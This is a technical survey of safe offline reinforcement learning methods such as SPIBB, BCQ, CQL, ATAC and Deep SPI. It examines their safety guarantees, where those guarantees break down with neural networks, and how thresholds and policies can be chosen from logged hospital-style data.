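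Buckman and colleagues class SPIBB as proximal, together with BCQ, BEAR and MBS. Like those methods, SPIBB falls back on an existing policy when data are scarce, but its fallback depends on counts, so it becomes uncertainty-aware as data accumulate. Buckman and colleagues also note that a penalty must be based on an uncertainty function to shrink properly with more data. In a finite problem with a fixed threshold, every state-action pair that the baseline keeps visiting eventually leaves the bootstrapped set. With ample data, SPIBB then becomes Basic RL and finds an optimal policy, provided the baseline sometimes takes the actions that policy requires.

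By contrast, BCQ with $\tau = 0.3$ never allows the rare dose in state B, because the dose still has a 1% share after 100 million visits. MBS behaves like BCQ if $b$ is fixed and like SPIBB if $b$ shrinks as $1/n$.

The neural versions of SPIBB have its advantage only if their counts or scores reflect the amount of data. A score based on action probability alone did as well as the full score on Seaquest, but with it deep-SPIBB would restrict a rare action as persistently as BCQ does.

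### The 2019 Atari benchmark

Fujimoto and colleagues left SPIBB-DQN out of the Atari benchmark that introduced discrete BCQ, so the benchmark does not compare the two directly. They explain that no implementation existed for large problems without ready-made pseudo-counts, and that building one would require many design choices and settings. They left out BEAR because it needs continuous actions, resembles BCQ, and has many settings to choose.

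The benchmark used nine games, each with 10 million transitions from one partly trained DQN. To add variety, the DQN took a random action 20% of the time in four-fifths of the episodes and almost never in the rest. Plain DQN and two of its variants mostly did worse than this noisy policy. BCQ scored highest in all nine games and had stable value estimates, but in most of them it only matched the same DQN without the added noise. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than to real improvement.

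The threshold explains much of this result. Averaged over episodes, about 16% of actions were random. In a game with four actions, the DQN's preferred action therefore had a probability of about 88% and each of the others about 4%, a ratio of 0.045, which is far below $\tau = 0.3$. Wherever the classifier recognised the preferred action, BCQ could choose only that action. The filter removed the noise, but also most opportunities to improve. A count-based method could have considered the other actions where data were plentiful, if it had a reliable way to count similar images. Deep-SPIBB later did slightly better than BCQ on Atari.

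### Support constraints and policy steps since 2020

Later methods also stay near the data, but in different ways. TD3+BC (2021) adds a penalty to the actor's objective for the squared distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones, and ReBRAC (2023) builds on it. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) computes its value targets using only actions in the dataset. Supported trust region optimisation (2023) limits each policy update to behaviour that the data support. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) places these methods in the line that began with BCQ and BEAR, though its own experiments build on TD3+BC and IQL.

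Buckman and colleagues expected uncertainty-aware methods to make proximal ones obsolete once networks could estimate uncertainty. The D4RL scores in the section on ensembles do not support this, since ReBRAC, a proximal method, was only slightly behind the uncertainty penalties on the walking tasks and matched the best of them in the mazes. SPIBB-DQN can't be ranked from these results, because D4RL's robots have continuous actions and it needs discrete ones.

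Choi and colleagues test whether an actor should move away from the data in one large step or in several small ones. This differs from the one-step improvement described with deep-SPIBB, where the Q-network evaluates only the old policy. Choi and colleagues train a chain of actors on the same Q-networks. The first stays near the logged actions, and each later actor stays near the one before it. A setting $T$ controls the total size of the steps. With only one actor, the method is ordinary TD3+BC.

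In theory, several steps can reach policies that one step cannot. The paper gives an example with two coordinates, starting at $(1,1)$. One step of size $h$ leads to $\big(\frac{1}{1+h}, \frac{1}{1+2h}\big)$. Two steps of size 1 lead to $\big(\frac14, \frac19\big)$. A single step would need $h = 3$ to bring the first coordinate to $\frac14$, but the second would then be $\frac17$ instead of $\frac19$.

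The practical test covered nine D4RL walking and running datasets with four random seeds each. The table gives mean scores over three ranges of $T$.

| Total step size $T$ | One actor | Four actors |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

A chain of four is much less sensitive to the setting, which is valuable when nobody can test the policy before using it. But the researchers identified these ranges after seeing the results, and values of $T$ chosen on some robots gave mixed results on others.

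The gain also may not come from moving the reference point, since average scores barely changed when Choi and colleagues tied all the later actors to the first one instead. A more likely reason is that only the first actor supplies actions for the training targets, and in a longer chain it stays closer to the data. The final actor can then move further from the data without feeding its errors back into the Q-values. The Atari tests of deep-SPIBB also favoured a strict limit in training and a looser one when acting. However, with IQL's values, longer chains failed on some expert datasets where a single actor did well.

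### Matching the method to the log and the baseline

SPIBB-DQN is the best of the three for a hospital with a written protocol, a short list of doses and a sensible measure of similarity between patients. It uses the protocol's real probabilities, which protect it in rarely visited states, and it can adopt an uncommon dose once enough patients have received it. The fallback policy also doesn't have to come from the log. If three hospitals pool their records, each can count patients across all three and still fall back on its own protocol. However, the safety theorem assumes that the baseline collected the data.

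If the baseline's probabilities are unknown, the choice depends mainly on how large and varied the log is. SPIBB-DQN can use an estimated baseline when the log is large and the counts are reliable. With a small log, the estimate is least reliable in the states where SPIBB-DQN depends on it most. MBS is then less likely to favor treatments that succeeded by chance, although it may drop treatments that the doctors used rarely but well.

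Discrete BCQ suits large image datasets with a finite set of actions, where useful pseudo-counts are hard to obtain. It works best when the logged policy is already good and most of its unusual actions are mistakes, as on Atari. It is a poor choice when only a small group of doctors uses the best treatment, because that treatment is then too rare, relative to the most common one, to pass BCQ's threshold. In either case, a filter for unfamiliar states is worth adding.

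For continuous actions, SPIBB-DQN is an option only if dividing the range into levels makes sense. Otherwise, BCQ is reasonable for expert data, and BEAR for data from mediocre or random policies. For a new project, ReBRAC is a better starting point than either, since it has strong results on D4RL and needs no separate uncertainty estimate. BCQ, BEAR and ReBRAC don't fall back on a known baseline, so a hospital that requires the new policy to match its protocol would have to check that separately.

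## What can still be guaranteed once counts are estimated

The safety theorem for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB applies to a table of states with exact counts. SPIBB-DQN and its successors keep the copying rule, but Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory no longer covers their method once a neural network approximates the values. The steps of the tabular proof show why, and which of the lost guarantees more data could restore.

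### How the tabular proof works

The proof begins with the estimated transition probabilities. If a state-action pair occurs $N$ times in the log, its estimates are averages of $N$ independent draws, and a concentration inequality limits how far such averages can stray from the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all pairs satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} \big| P^*(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a) \big| \;\le\; e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N} \log \frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

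The factor $|S||A|$ comes from a union bound, because the chance that at least one of many estimates is badly wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. The factor $2^{|S|}$ is the number of sets of next states that the inequality has to cover.

Pairs in the bootstrapped set have too few visits for this inequality to be useful. Laroche and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a well-sampled action, together with everything the baseline does afterwards until the new policy next has a free choice, as one long action. Because the baseline collected the log, the log contains direct samples of these long actions' outcomes. Each long action has at least $N_\wedge$ samples, even if it passes through rare pairs.

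An error of at most $e$ in every long action changes the value of any allowed policy by at most $2eV_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The algorithm solves the estimated process exactly, so the policy it returns scores at least as high there as the baseline. But the estimated process may overestimate the new policy's value and underestimate the baseline's, each by up to this bound, which gives the factor of 4 in the theorem. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 would suffice, but have not proved it.

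### Where each step fails

A patient's state is a list of continuous measurements, so $|S|$ is infinite and so is the bound. The number of states matters in practice too. Suppose a dose has no effect and half of all patients recover anyway. In a group of five, all five recover with probability 1/32. This may not happen in any of 25 such groups, but it happens in about 3,100 of 100,000, and a learner looking for the best results will find those groups. Dividing the measurements into cells makes the number of states finite but still large. With the helicopter's states divided into 10,000 cells, its discount factor of 0.9, $\delta = 0.1$ and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the highest return, the formula requires about 2.2 billion visits per state-action pair. The helicopter logs had 10,000 to 30,000 transitions in total.

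The concentration inequality requires independent samples of the state-action pair itself, but a pseudo-count includes samples of other pairs, weighted by similarity. For example, a robot whose state is its position on a map may be at the top of a cliff, while the log contains 25 steps east by robots at the foot of the cliff, 0.2 away on the map. With the similarity $1-d$, those steps give a pseudo-count of $25 \times 0.8 = 20$. All 25 were safe, but a robot that steps east from the top will fall. More data from the foot of the cliff would raise the pseudo-count without improving the estimate for the top.

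Pooling counts is harmless if the pooled state-action pairs behave alike. Engelen and colleagues merge the counts of pairs known to share the same transition probabilities, such as squares of an icy grid with the same chance of slipping, and the safety proof still holds. Pseudo-counts rely on the same likeness, but it is not known to hold. If neighbours are only approximately alike, one could add a term for the difference to the error bound, but that term would not shrink as the count grows. At a discount factor of 0.95, the theorem multiplies errors in the transition probabilities by 80, so a difference of 0.01 would weaken the guarantee by 0.8 in a task where no return exceeds 1.

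The samples may also depend on each other. For example, 20 records can come from one patient whom nurses examined hourly. They count as nearly 20 similar cases, but anything unusual and unrecorded about that patient affects all of them.

A network may also fail to solve the estimated process. In a table, repeated updates always converge. Suppose instead that a network has a single weight $w$ and values state X at $w$ and state Y at $2w$. The log contains transitions from X to Y with no reward, and the recording stops at Y. The true values are zero. With a discount factor of 0.95, the target for X is $0.95 \times 2w = 1.9w$, so each round of fitting nearly doubles the weight. Starting from 0.01, it exceeds 6 after ten rounds. The SPIBB target does not prevent this, because copying the baseline in Y still uses the network's value for Y.

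In a table, the estimated reward and transitions of a pair depend only on that pair's own data. A network's weights are shared, so data on one pair alter the values of others. Suppose a simple network assigns a dose of size $x$ the value $wx$. The log has 1,000 patients on dose 1 with an average outcome of 0.5, 1,000 on dose 2 with an average of 1, and 50 on dose 4 with an average of 0. The best fit is $w = 0.43$, which gives dose 4 a value of 1.72, the highest of the three. The count of 50 is correct and passes any threshold used in the experiments, so SPIBB-DQN would give everyone dose 4, the worst dose. A table would have given that dose a value of 0. Real networks are far more flexible, but they too fit rare cases less closely than common ones.

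The regrouping step requires the copied policy to be the one that produced the log. Suppose doctors give a drug only to patients with a normal heart trace, but the log omits the trace. In the log, 30% of similar patients received the drug and did well. A policy that copies the baseline by giving the drug to a random 30% will give it to some patients with abnormal traces, so it does worse than the doctors even though it matches their recorded frequencies exactly.

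### The size of the original guarantee

Even where every step holds, the guarantee is weak. Wienhöft and colleagues rearrange the theorem to show how many visits a pair needs for a given tolerated loss $\zeta$, leaving out the gain measured in the estimated process:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{max}^2}{\zeta^2 (1-\gamma)^2} \log \frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

With 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, returns of at most 1, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the required count is about 32 million visits per state-action pair ($1{,}280{,}000 \times 24.9$). Engelen and colleagues print a similar formula with $\zeta$ unsquared, which would make the requirement ten times too small here. The experiments used thresholds of 5 to 20.

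At a threshold of 20, the bound permits a loss of 126. No policy can lose more than 2 when returns lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is uninformative until the threshold reaches about 80,000. On the 25-cell grid, where returns are never negative and the baseline scores 0.4, the threshold must be about 2 million just to rule out a policy that never reaches the goal.

Wienhöft and colleagues tightened the bound by splitting each transition into a chain of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the patient moves to the first possible state, the next is whether the patient moves to the second if not the first, and so on. Each question has only two answers, which removes the factor $2^{|S|}$ and changes the logarithm to $\log(8|S|^2|A|^2/\delta)$. The transformation appears only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. In the 25-state example, the required number of visits falls to about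 17 million. A second version lowers it further by replacing the concentration inequality with an exact calculation for two outcomes. With 100 states, however, both versions still require more than 10 million visits per pair, compared with about 100 million for the original bound.

Support for the practical tabular method therefore already came from experiments. Scholl and colleagues tested the bounds of all the provably safe algorithms and likewise found that these bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

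The theorem still explains why the method copies the baseline's probabilities exactly where it is uncertain, and why the log should come from the baseline. In this example, SPIBB needs more visits per pair than the 8 million or so required by the comparable earlier guarantee for Basic RL, but only for pairs where it changes the policy. Basic RL needed them for every pair, including those the baseline almost never takes. The formula also shows how the threshold should vary between problems. For example, doubling the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ quadruples the number of visits required. Under the tighter analysis, a threshold of 11 gives the guarantee that previously required 20. In grid tests with 1,000 repetitions per dataset size, the sharper of the two new bounds let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data.

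Networks also lose the assurance that more data will eventually solve the problem. With a table, a hospital can in principle keep collecting records until it has a real guarantee, but the cliff and the single-weight network go wrong however long the log is. An exploring agent does not need to recognise every unfamiliar state, but a safe one does, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* concludes that methods borrowed from exploration are not robust enough for that.

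### Two theorems for the soft version

Soft-SPIBB has two safety theorems with different conditions. The stronger one applies to policies that are "advantageous" over the baseline, which means that in every state

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \Big( Q^{\pi_b}_{\hat M}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}_{\hat M}(s) \Big) \ge 0.$$

Suppose that, in the estimated process, choosing the current action with the new policy is at least as good as choosing it with the baseline when the baseline makes all later decisions. If the new policy also stays within the budget $\varepsilon$, with uncertainty measured as $\sqrt{(2/N)\log(2|S||A|/\delta)}$, then with high probability its value is at most $\varepsilon V_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's.

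This bound has no factor $2^{|S|}$, and a small enough budget always makes it meaningful. In the 25-state example, a tolerated loss of 0.1 corresponds to a budget of 0.005. With 20 visits to each of two actions, the policy can then move a probability of about 0.003 from one action to the other. Moving all the probability requires about 2.4 million visits to each action. The best budgets in the tabular experiments were between 0.5 and 2, but a budget of 0.5 permits a loss of 10 when uncertainty is measured as in the theorem.

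Nadjahi and colleagues note that their algorithms meet the advantage condition if stopped after one round of policy improvement. In later rounds, the Q-values are for the updated policy rather than the baseline. A low first dose may then look best because the new policy follows it with a higher one, even though it would be a poor choice if the baseline made the later decisions.

For the usual version with many rounds, Nadjahi and colleagues give a second theorem, which assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast. Under the baseline, the expected uncertainty of the next pair must be at most $\kappa$ times that of the current one, for some $\kappa$ below $1/\gamma$. The bound is also looser, growing with the cube of the horizon.

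Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for every discount factor $\gamma$ above zero. In their counterexample, a starting state has one action, which leads to $n$ final states with equal probability. The visits divide among the final states, so the average uncertainty there is at least $\sqrt n$ times that at the start. The assumption fails once $\sqrt n$ exceeds $1/\gamma$, so two final states are enough at a discount factor of 0.95. For example, if 20 patients receive a dose and ten go on to each of two conditions, the uncertainty rises by a factor of 1.41, but the assumption allows less than 1.053. Hospital data often branch like this, and the assumption could then hold only if other routes into the same conditions added enough visits there.

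The approximate algorithm that Nadjahi and colleagues recommend is therefore not provably safe when it runs for more than one round. Scholl and colleagues fixed this by enforcing the advantage condition in every round, and proved that the resulting algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, is safe. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) adds the same condition to Soft-SPIBB for several reward functions, so that a policy cannot do better on one by doing worse on another. All these proofs concern finite problems. With pseudo-counts in place of counts, the advantage condition is still easy to compute, but it relies on the network's estimate of $Q^{\pi_b}$.

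### Copying an estimated baseline

The tabular proof also extends to a baseline inferred from the log. If the algorithm estimates each action's probability by its frequency in the state, the tolerated loss rises from $\zeta$ to

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{3\,|S|\,|A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories and the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta-2\delta'$. The extra term depends on trajectories because all the transitions in one trajectory share the same early events. No threshold can reduce it. With 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and $\delta' = 0.05$, about 25 million trajectories would bring it down to 0.1. One step of the proof is also informal, since it treats the estimated baseline as though it had collected the data, when in fact the data produced the estimate.

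On the helicopter task, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* compared two estimates, neither of which the theorem covers. One is the classifier described earlier. The other divides the pseudo-count of each action by the sum of the pseudo-counts of all actions. Used as a policy, the count-based estimate performs even worse than the classifier. With 10,000 transitions, it averaged 1.26, while the true baseline averaged 2.27. The table gives the average score of the policies trained with each estimate, followed by the share of runs that beat the true baseline's average.

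| Baseline copied | Rule | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | hard threshold | 2.85 / 92.8% | 3.34 / 99.2% |
| True | soft budget | 2.99 / 99.0% | 3.54 / 100% |
| Classifier | hard threshold | 2.29 / 58.2% | 2.97 / 97.3% |
| Classifier | soft budget | 2.48 / 76.0% | 3.30 / 99.6% |
| Count-based | hard threshold | 2.23 / 51.4% | 2.75 / 93.0% |
| Count-based | soft budget | 2.66 / 78.5% | 3.45 / 98.0% |

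The soft rule is much less sensitive to a poor estimate. On the larger log, its average with the count-based baseline is only 0.09 below its average with the true baseline, even though the count-based baseline loses a whole point by itself. This is probably because the hard rule has to reproduce every mistake in an uncertain probability, while the soft rule can use some of its budget to correct it. On the smaller log, though, more than one soft run in five did worse than the true baseline. At the first percentile, the soft rule with the classifier scored 1.71 on 3,000 transitions and 2.47 on 10,000.

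On random finite problems, with 250,000 runs per setting, an estimated baseline even gave slightly higher averages than the true one. The researchers suggest that the new policy benefits in states where the estimate happens to favour good actions and learns to avoid states where it favours bad ones. This raises the average but does not protect the worst runs. On very small logs, the first percentile of SPIBB with an estimated baseline fell close to that of plain imitation. A hospital without a written protocol should therefore check how many separate patients its log contains before relying on an estimated baseline.

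### What conservative Q-learning guarantees

Some other offline methods also have safety theorems. The theorem for Conservative Q-learning (CQL), in the 2020 paper *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, depends on counts, even though the algorithm does not use them when it runs.

In a finite problem, CQL amounts to maximising performance in the estimated process minus a penalty for departing from the logged behaviour $\hat\beta$. The penalty in each state is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times

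$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\beta(a \mid s)} - 1 \right),$$

averaged over the states that the new policy visits. This is zero for a policy that copies $\hat\beta$ and large for one that favours rare actions. With high probability, the new policy does at least as well as $\hat\beta$ up to a loss of

$$\zeta = 2 \left( \frac{C_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{max} C_P}{(1-\gamma)^2} \right) \mathbb{E}_s \left[ \sqrt{\frac{|A|\,(D(s)+1)}{n(s)}} \right] - \Big( \rho(\pi,\hat M) - \rho(\hat\beta,\hat M) \Big),$$

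where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and $C_r$ and $C_P$ come from concentration inequalities for rewards and transitions. The last bracket is the predicted gain. It is at least as large as the penalty, because copying $\hat\beta$ incurs no penalty and the algorithm chose something that scored at least as well.

$D(s)$ implicitly accounts for the count of each action. For example, if a state occurs 100 times and doctors gave a certain dose in 4 of them, a policy that always gives this dose has $D(s)+1 = 1/0.04 = 25$. Then $(D(s)+1)/n(s) = 25/100 = 1/4$, which is the inverse of the dose's count.

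When the states can be listed in a table, the hospital can calculate every part of this bound. With continuous measurements, $n(s)$ is at most 1 almost everywhere. At a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, the factor in front of $C_P$ alone is 760, while no return can exceed 20. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, CQL's value estimates stay below the true values for linear functions and for a linearised model of a neural network. That result concerns a policy's estimated value, and the theorem on safe improvement still covers only finite problems. The theorem also compares the new policy with $\hat\beta$, so a hospital that wants a guarantee relative to its actual protocol would have to add the error in estimating that protocol.

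### Training against an adversarial critic

Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC), which Ching-An Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a guarantee that needs neither counts nor a finite set of states. It replaces them with an assumption about the functions that the network can represent. The method is a game between an actor $\pi$ and a critic $f$, which plays the part of the Q-function. Let

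$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal D} \Big[ \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s) f(s,a') - f(s,a) \Big]$$

be the actor's advantage over the logged actions according to $f$, and let $E(\pi,f)$ be the mean squared difference between $f$ and its own training target (the Bellman error). For each policy, the critic picks the function $f_\pi$ that minimises $L + \beta E$. It tries to make the actor look bad compared with the doctors, but pays for contradicting the data. The actor then picks the policy with the highest $L(\pi,f_\pi)$.

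Suppose the log is unlimited and represents the long-run behaviour of the data-collecting policy $\mu$, and that the critic can represent the true $Q^\pi$ of every policy the actor can choose. Then

$$(1-\gamma)\big(\rho(\pi,M^*) - \rho(\mu,M^*)\big) = L(\pi,Q^\pi) \ge L(\pi,f_\pi) + \beta E(\pi,f_\pi) \ge L(\pi,f_\pi).$$

The equality is a standard identity for the difference in performance between two policies. The first inequality holds because $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error and the critic minimizes the objective. An actor that copies $\mu$ scores zero for any critic, so for every $\beta \ge 0$ the best policy scores at least zero and therefore performs at least as well as $\mu$.

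A small example shows what $\beta$ does. Doctors give dose A to 90% of patients and dose B to 10%, with immediate outcomes. A is worth 0. The critic can assign B a value of either 2, which is correct, or −1, which has an error of $0.1 \times 3^2 = 0.9$. If the actor moves a probability of $m$ from A to B, the critic's loss is $2m$ with the correct value and $-m + 0.9\beta$ with the wrong one, so minimizing the loss selects the correct value as long as $m$ is below $0.3\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ the actor imitates the doctors, with $\beta = 1$ it moves a probability of about 0.3 to B, and with $\beta = 3$ or more it gives everyone B. A poor choice of $\beta$ forgoes possible improvement but does not make the policy worse than the doctors'. SPIBB's threshold and CQL's $\alpha$ do not provide this protection in practice, since a threshold of zero or a tiny $\alpha$ brings back unprotected learning.

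With a finite log, the guarantee gains an error term that shrinks as data accumulate, provided $\beta$ does not grow too fast with the amount of data. The important assumption is that the critic can represent the true Q-values. If dose B is worth −1 but the critic can only assign it a value of 1 or 2, both values favour B, and the actor will give it to everyone. A hospital generally cannot tell from the log whether the critic's functions include the true Q-values of policies that nobody has tried. It can more easily check whether the actor can imitate its doctors, by predicting treatments in records set aside for the purpose. The theorem also assumes that the actor and critic both find their best moves, whereas the neural version takes alternating gradient steps and may stop elsewhere.

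### Deep SPI

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove a safety theorem for learned representations. It applies to online learning, where the agent collects more data with each new policy. An encoder turns each state into a shorter description, and a world model predicts the reward and the next description.

The encoder introduces a new way to fail. Suppose it treats two kinds of patient as identical because they do equally well under the present treatment, and the earlier data provide no basis for telling them apart. A new drug has a value of 2 for 99 patients in 100 and −200 for the remaining one. The first results look good, the agent starts giving the drug to everyone, and the average outcome becomes slightly negative.

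The remedy is to take small steps. Let $D$ be the largest ratio between an action's new and old probabilities in any state. The theorem requires $D$ to stay below $1/\gamma$. The chance of reaching a rarely visited region after $t$ steps can grow by at most $D^t$, while discounting shrinks its importance by $\gamma^t$, so the combined effect stays bounded if $\gamma D$ is below 1. The new policy's gain in the real environment is then at least its gain in the world model minus

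$$\zeta = T \left( \frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K L_P \right) \left( \frac{1}{1/D - \gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \right).$$

Here $T$ is the average episode length under the old policy, $L_R$ is the average error of the predicted reward, and $L_P$ is the average distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next description. $L_R$ and $L_P$ are averages over the old policy's data. $K$ measures how sharply values can change between similar descriptions. The theorem also requires a discount factor above 0.5, a fixed encoder during each update, and episodes that eventually end.

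At a discount factor of 0.95, the share of patients who receive a given dose can rise from 20% to at most about 21% in one update. With $D = 1.02$ and episodes of ten steps, $\zeta$ is about 529 times the combined model error. For a tolerated loss of 0.1, the average reward error would have to be below 0.0002 even if the transition estimates were perfect.

A user can check much of this. The ratio $D$ is easy to compute for a short list of descriptions, and episode length is easy to estimate. For discrete descriptions, the constants in $K$ are known, and the paper gives a version of the theorem with confidence bounds from samples. The transition error is harder to check because the data contain only one next state per decision, not the whole distribution. The paper's suggested upper bound compares the observed next description with one drawn from the model. If half the patients recover after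 a dose, a perfect model has a true error of zero, but the observed and drawn outcomes differ half the time, so the bound gives 0.5. The bound is tight only when outcomes are nearly deterministic.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, relaxes the limit on $D$. It adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online method that removes the incentive for large changes in probability without forbidding them, and includes the model's errors in the quantity it limits. In a small maze built to reproduce the encoder problem, PPO merged the two critical positions and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and reached about 8. DeepSPI also scored higher overall than PPO on 57 Atari games. However, these results don't confirm the theorem. With common PPO settings for Atari (a discount factor of 0.99 and a clipping range of 0.1), ratios of up to 1.1 incur no penalty, but the theorem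 requires them to be below 1.0101.

A hospital could use its existing log to apply the theorem to one small policy change, because the old policy generated that log. Each further change would require treating patients under the intermediate policy and recording the results, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

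## Choosing the threshold and testing the policy before use

The theoretical threshold is in the millions of visits, which is too high to be practical. Thresholds from published experiments are little help, because each is specific to one way of counting. A hospital therefore has to find a threshold from its own log, then decide without a simulator whether the resulting policy is good enough for patients.

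Unlike that of five exact visits in a table, the meaning of a pseudo-count of 5 depends on the similarity cut-off (the two published formulas for the helicopter task differ widely on the same cases), the units of measurement or, with a density model, the size of a training step. Scores from random networks are no easier to carry over between tasks. Even after rescaling their scores, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had to search budgets of 0.1 to 3 on Cartpole and Catch and 0.001 to 0.1 on Atari.

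### Calibrating the threshold on the log

Calibration starts with setting some patients aside and computing pseudo-counts for their records from the other patients' records. Otherwise, each logged state-action pair would add to its own pseudo-count. The split should be by patient because hourly records from the same person resemble each other.

One useful number is the share of the baseline's behaviour that a threshold freezes. For $n$ held-out states $s_i$, it is

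$$m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{a\,:\,(s_i,a) \in \mathcal B} \pi_b(a \mid s_i).$$

At $m = 1$ the new policy is the baseline, and at $m = 0$ it is unconstrained. In the earlier example, four doses had baseline probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and pseudo-counts of 40, 12, 3 and 1. A threshold of 5 freezes 0.2 of the probability. A threshold of 20 freezes 0.5, but it leaves only one dose outside the bootstrapped set, so the policy there can't change. The number of states with at least two actions outside the bootstrapped set is therefore worth recording too.

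An engineer who switches to another pseudo-count can pick a threshold that freezes the same share of the same log as before. Keeping that share fixed as the log grows would be a mistake, because some doses would then stay frozen no matter how many patients had received them.

A deletion test shows whether the threshold freezes the right pairs, which can't be judged from the share of pairs frozen. The test removes every patient with kidney failure who received a high dose, recomputes the counts, and measures how many of the removed cases still pass the threshold. The log no longer contains such cases, so any that pass do so because of other kinds of patient, and a doctor can judge whether those patients are comparable. Most ordinary held-out cases should pass. If 90% of them do, but so do 40% of the removed cases, the similarity measure is too loose or the threshold is too low. Swapping doses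 between patients is a quicker way to make unfamiliar pairs, but many of the resulting pairs will be common.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing predicted with observed returns. Train the network with an infinite threshold, so that it estimates the baseline's Q-values, and look up what happened to the held-out patients after each decision. Keep only the pairs that the network rates above the baseline's average for that state, since these are the ones the algorithm would favour. Then group them by pseudo-count. The results might look like this:

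| Pseudo-count | Mean predicted return | Mean observed return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 10 to 30 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| above 30 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

With these invented figures, a threshold of about 10 would be sensible. Averages are better than squared errors here because squared errors also include the chance variation between patients. If patients either recover (1) or don't (0), each band needs about 600 independent cases for a standard error of 0.02. If the gap does not shrink as the pseudo-count rises, the count is measuring the wrong thing and changing the threshold won't help. The comparison covers only the baseline's Q-values, because doctors made all the later decisions in the log.

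### How the published experiments chose their settings

The published deep results avoided this problem by testing policies in the simulator. Laroche and colleagues state in their reproducibility checklist that they needed no validation set and tested in the true environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared deep-SPIBB settings by running each trained policy for 50 episodes, and called offline tuning an open challenge.

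This is normal practice in the field. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of holding buses at stops, also tuned its main results in the "real environment" before trying a selection from data alone. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes fixing the range of every setting in advance and reporting the score that a method reaches after a given number of trial episodes. This would show how many trials the tuning takes, which matters in a hospital because each trial episode is a patient.

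### Choosing settings from data alone

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is the usual tool for estimating a policy's return offline. It keeps the finished policy $\pi$ fixed and trains a new Q-network with the same form of target as Soft-SPIBB-DQN. The average Q-value in the starting states is the estimate of the return. One runs FQE on the policy from each candidate threshold and compares the estimates.

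Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated control tasks with 256 policies each. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value. The Q-networks from training overestimated the returns on every task, and on the humanoid tasks they made the worst algorithm look like the best. FQE greatly reduced the overestimation. Its ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks for the two algorithms that stay near the logged behaviour, but it ranked policies poorly on the humanoid tasks for the algorithm without that restraint.

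This is encouraging for baseline bootstrapping, whose policies stay near the baseline where data are thin, though the study did not include this method. A hospital should run FQE on patients not used for training, because otherwise a lucky outcome that biased the policy would bias the evaluation too. It can also run FQE on the baseline, whose actual average return is known from the log. If that estimate is off by more than the gain FQE predicts for the new policy, FQE's ranking of thresholds is not very reliable.

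No selection method works in every case. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, picking the best policy from a set is as hard as estimating a policy's value. The proof adds an option with a known reward and has the selection method choose between it and the policy. Raising that reward when the method picks the policy, and lowering it otherwise, gives a close estimate of the policy's value after a few rounds. The number of episodes required can therefore grow as $|A|^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, $H$ the number of decisions and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error. For 25 doses, five decisions and an error of 0.1, that is about 39 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

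In their experiments on two Atari games, they split a million transitions in half, trained policies on one half and used the other to choose among them. Neither FQE nor their own method, identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES), consistently beat a random choice. IBES picks the Q-function that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation for an optimal policy. On two small control tasks, using FQE to pick ten candidates and IBES to choose among them worked better than either method alone. However, IBES is poorly suited to SPIBB-DQN. It would tend to favour a threshold of zero, because its equation takes a maximum over all actions, as DQN's training target does.

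FQE has its own settings, such as the size of its network, and Paine and colleagues left open how to choose them. Picking the Q-function with the smallest squared error against its own targets on held-out data can favour a wrong one, because squared error penalises the correct function for chance outcomes that nobody could predict. Suppose a dose leads to one of two conditions with equal probability, with true values of 0 and 1, and ignore discounting. The correct Q-function gives the dose 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 at the first step and 0 at the second. A wrong Q-function that also gives the dose 0.5, but gives the two conditions 0.25 and 0.75, has an error of 0.0625 at each step, so its total error is half as large.

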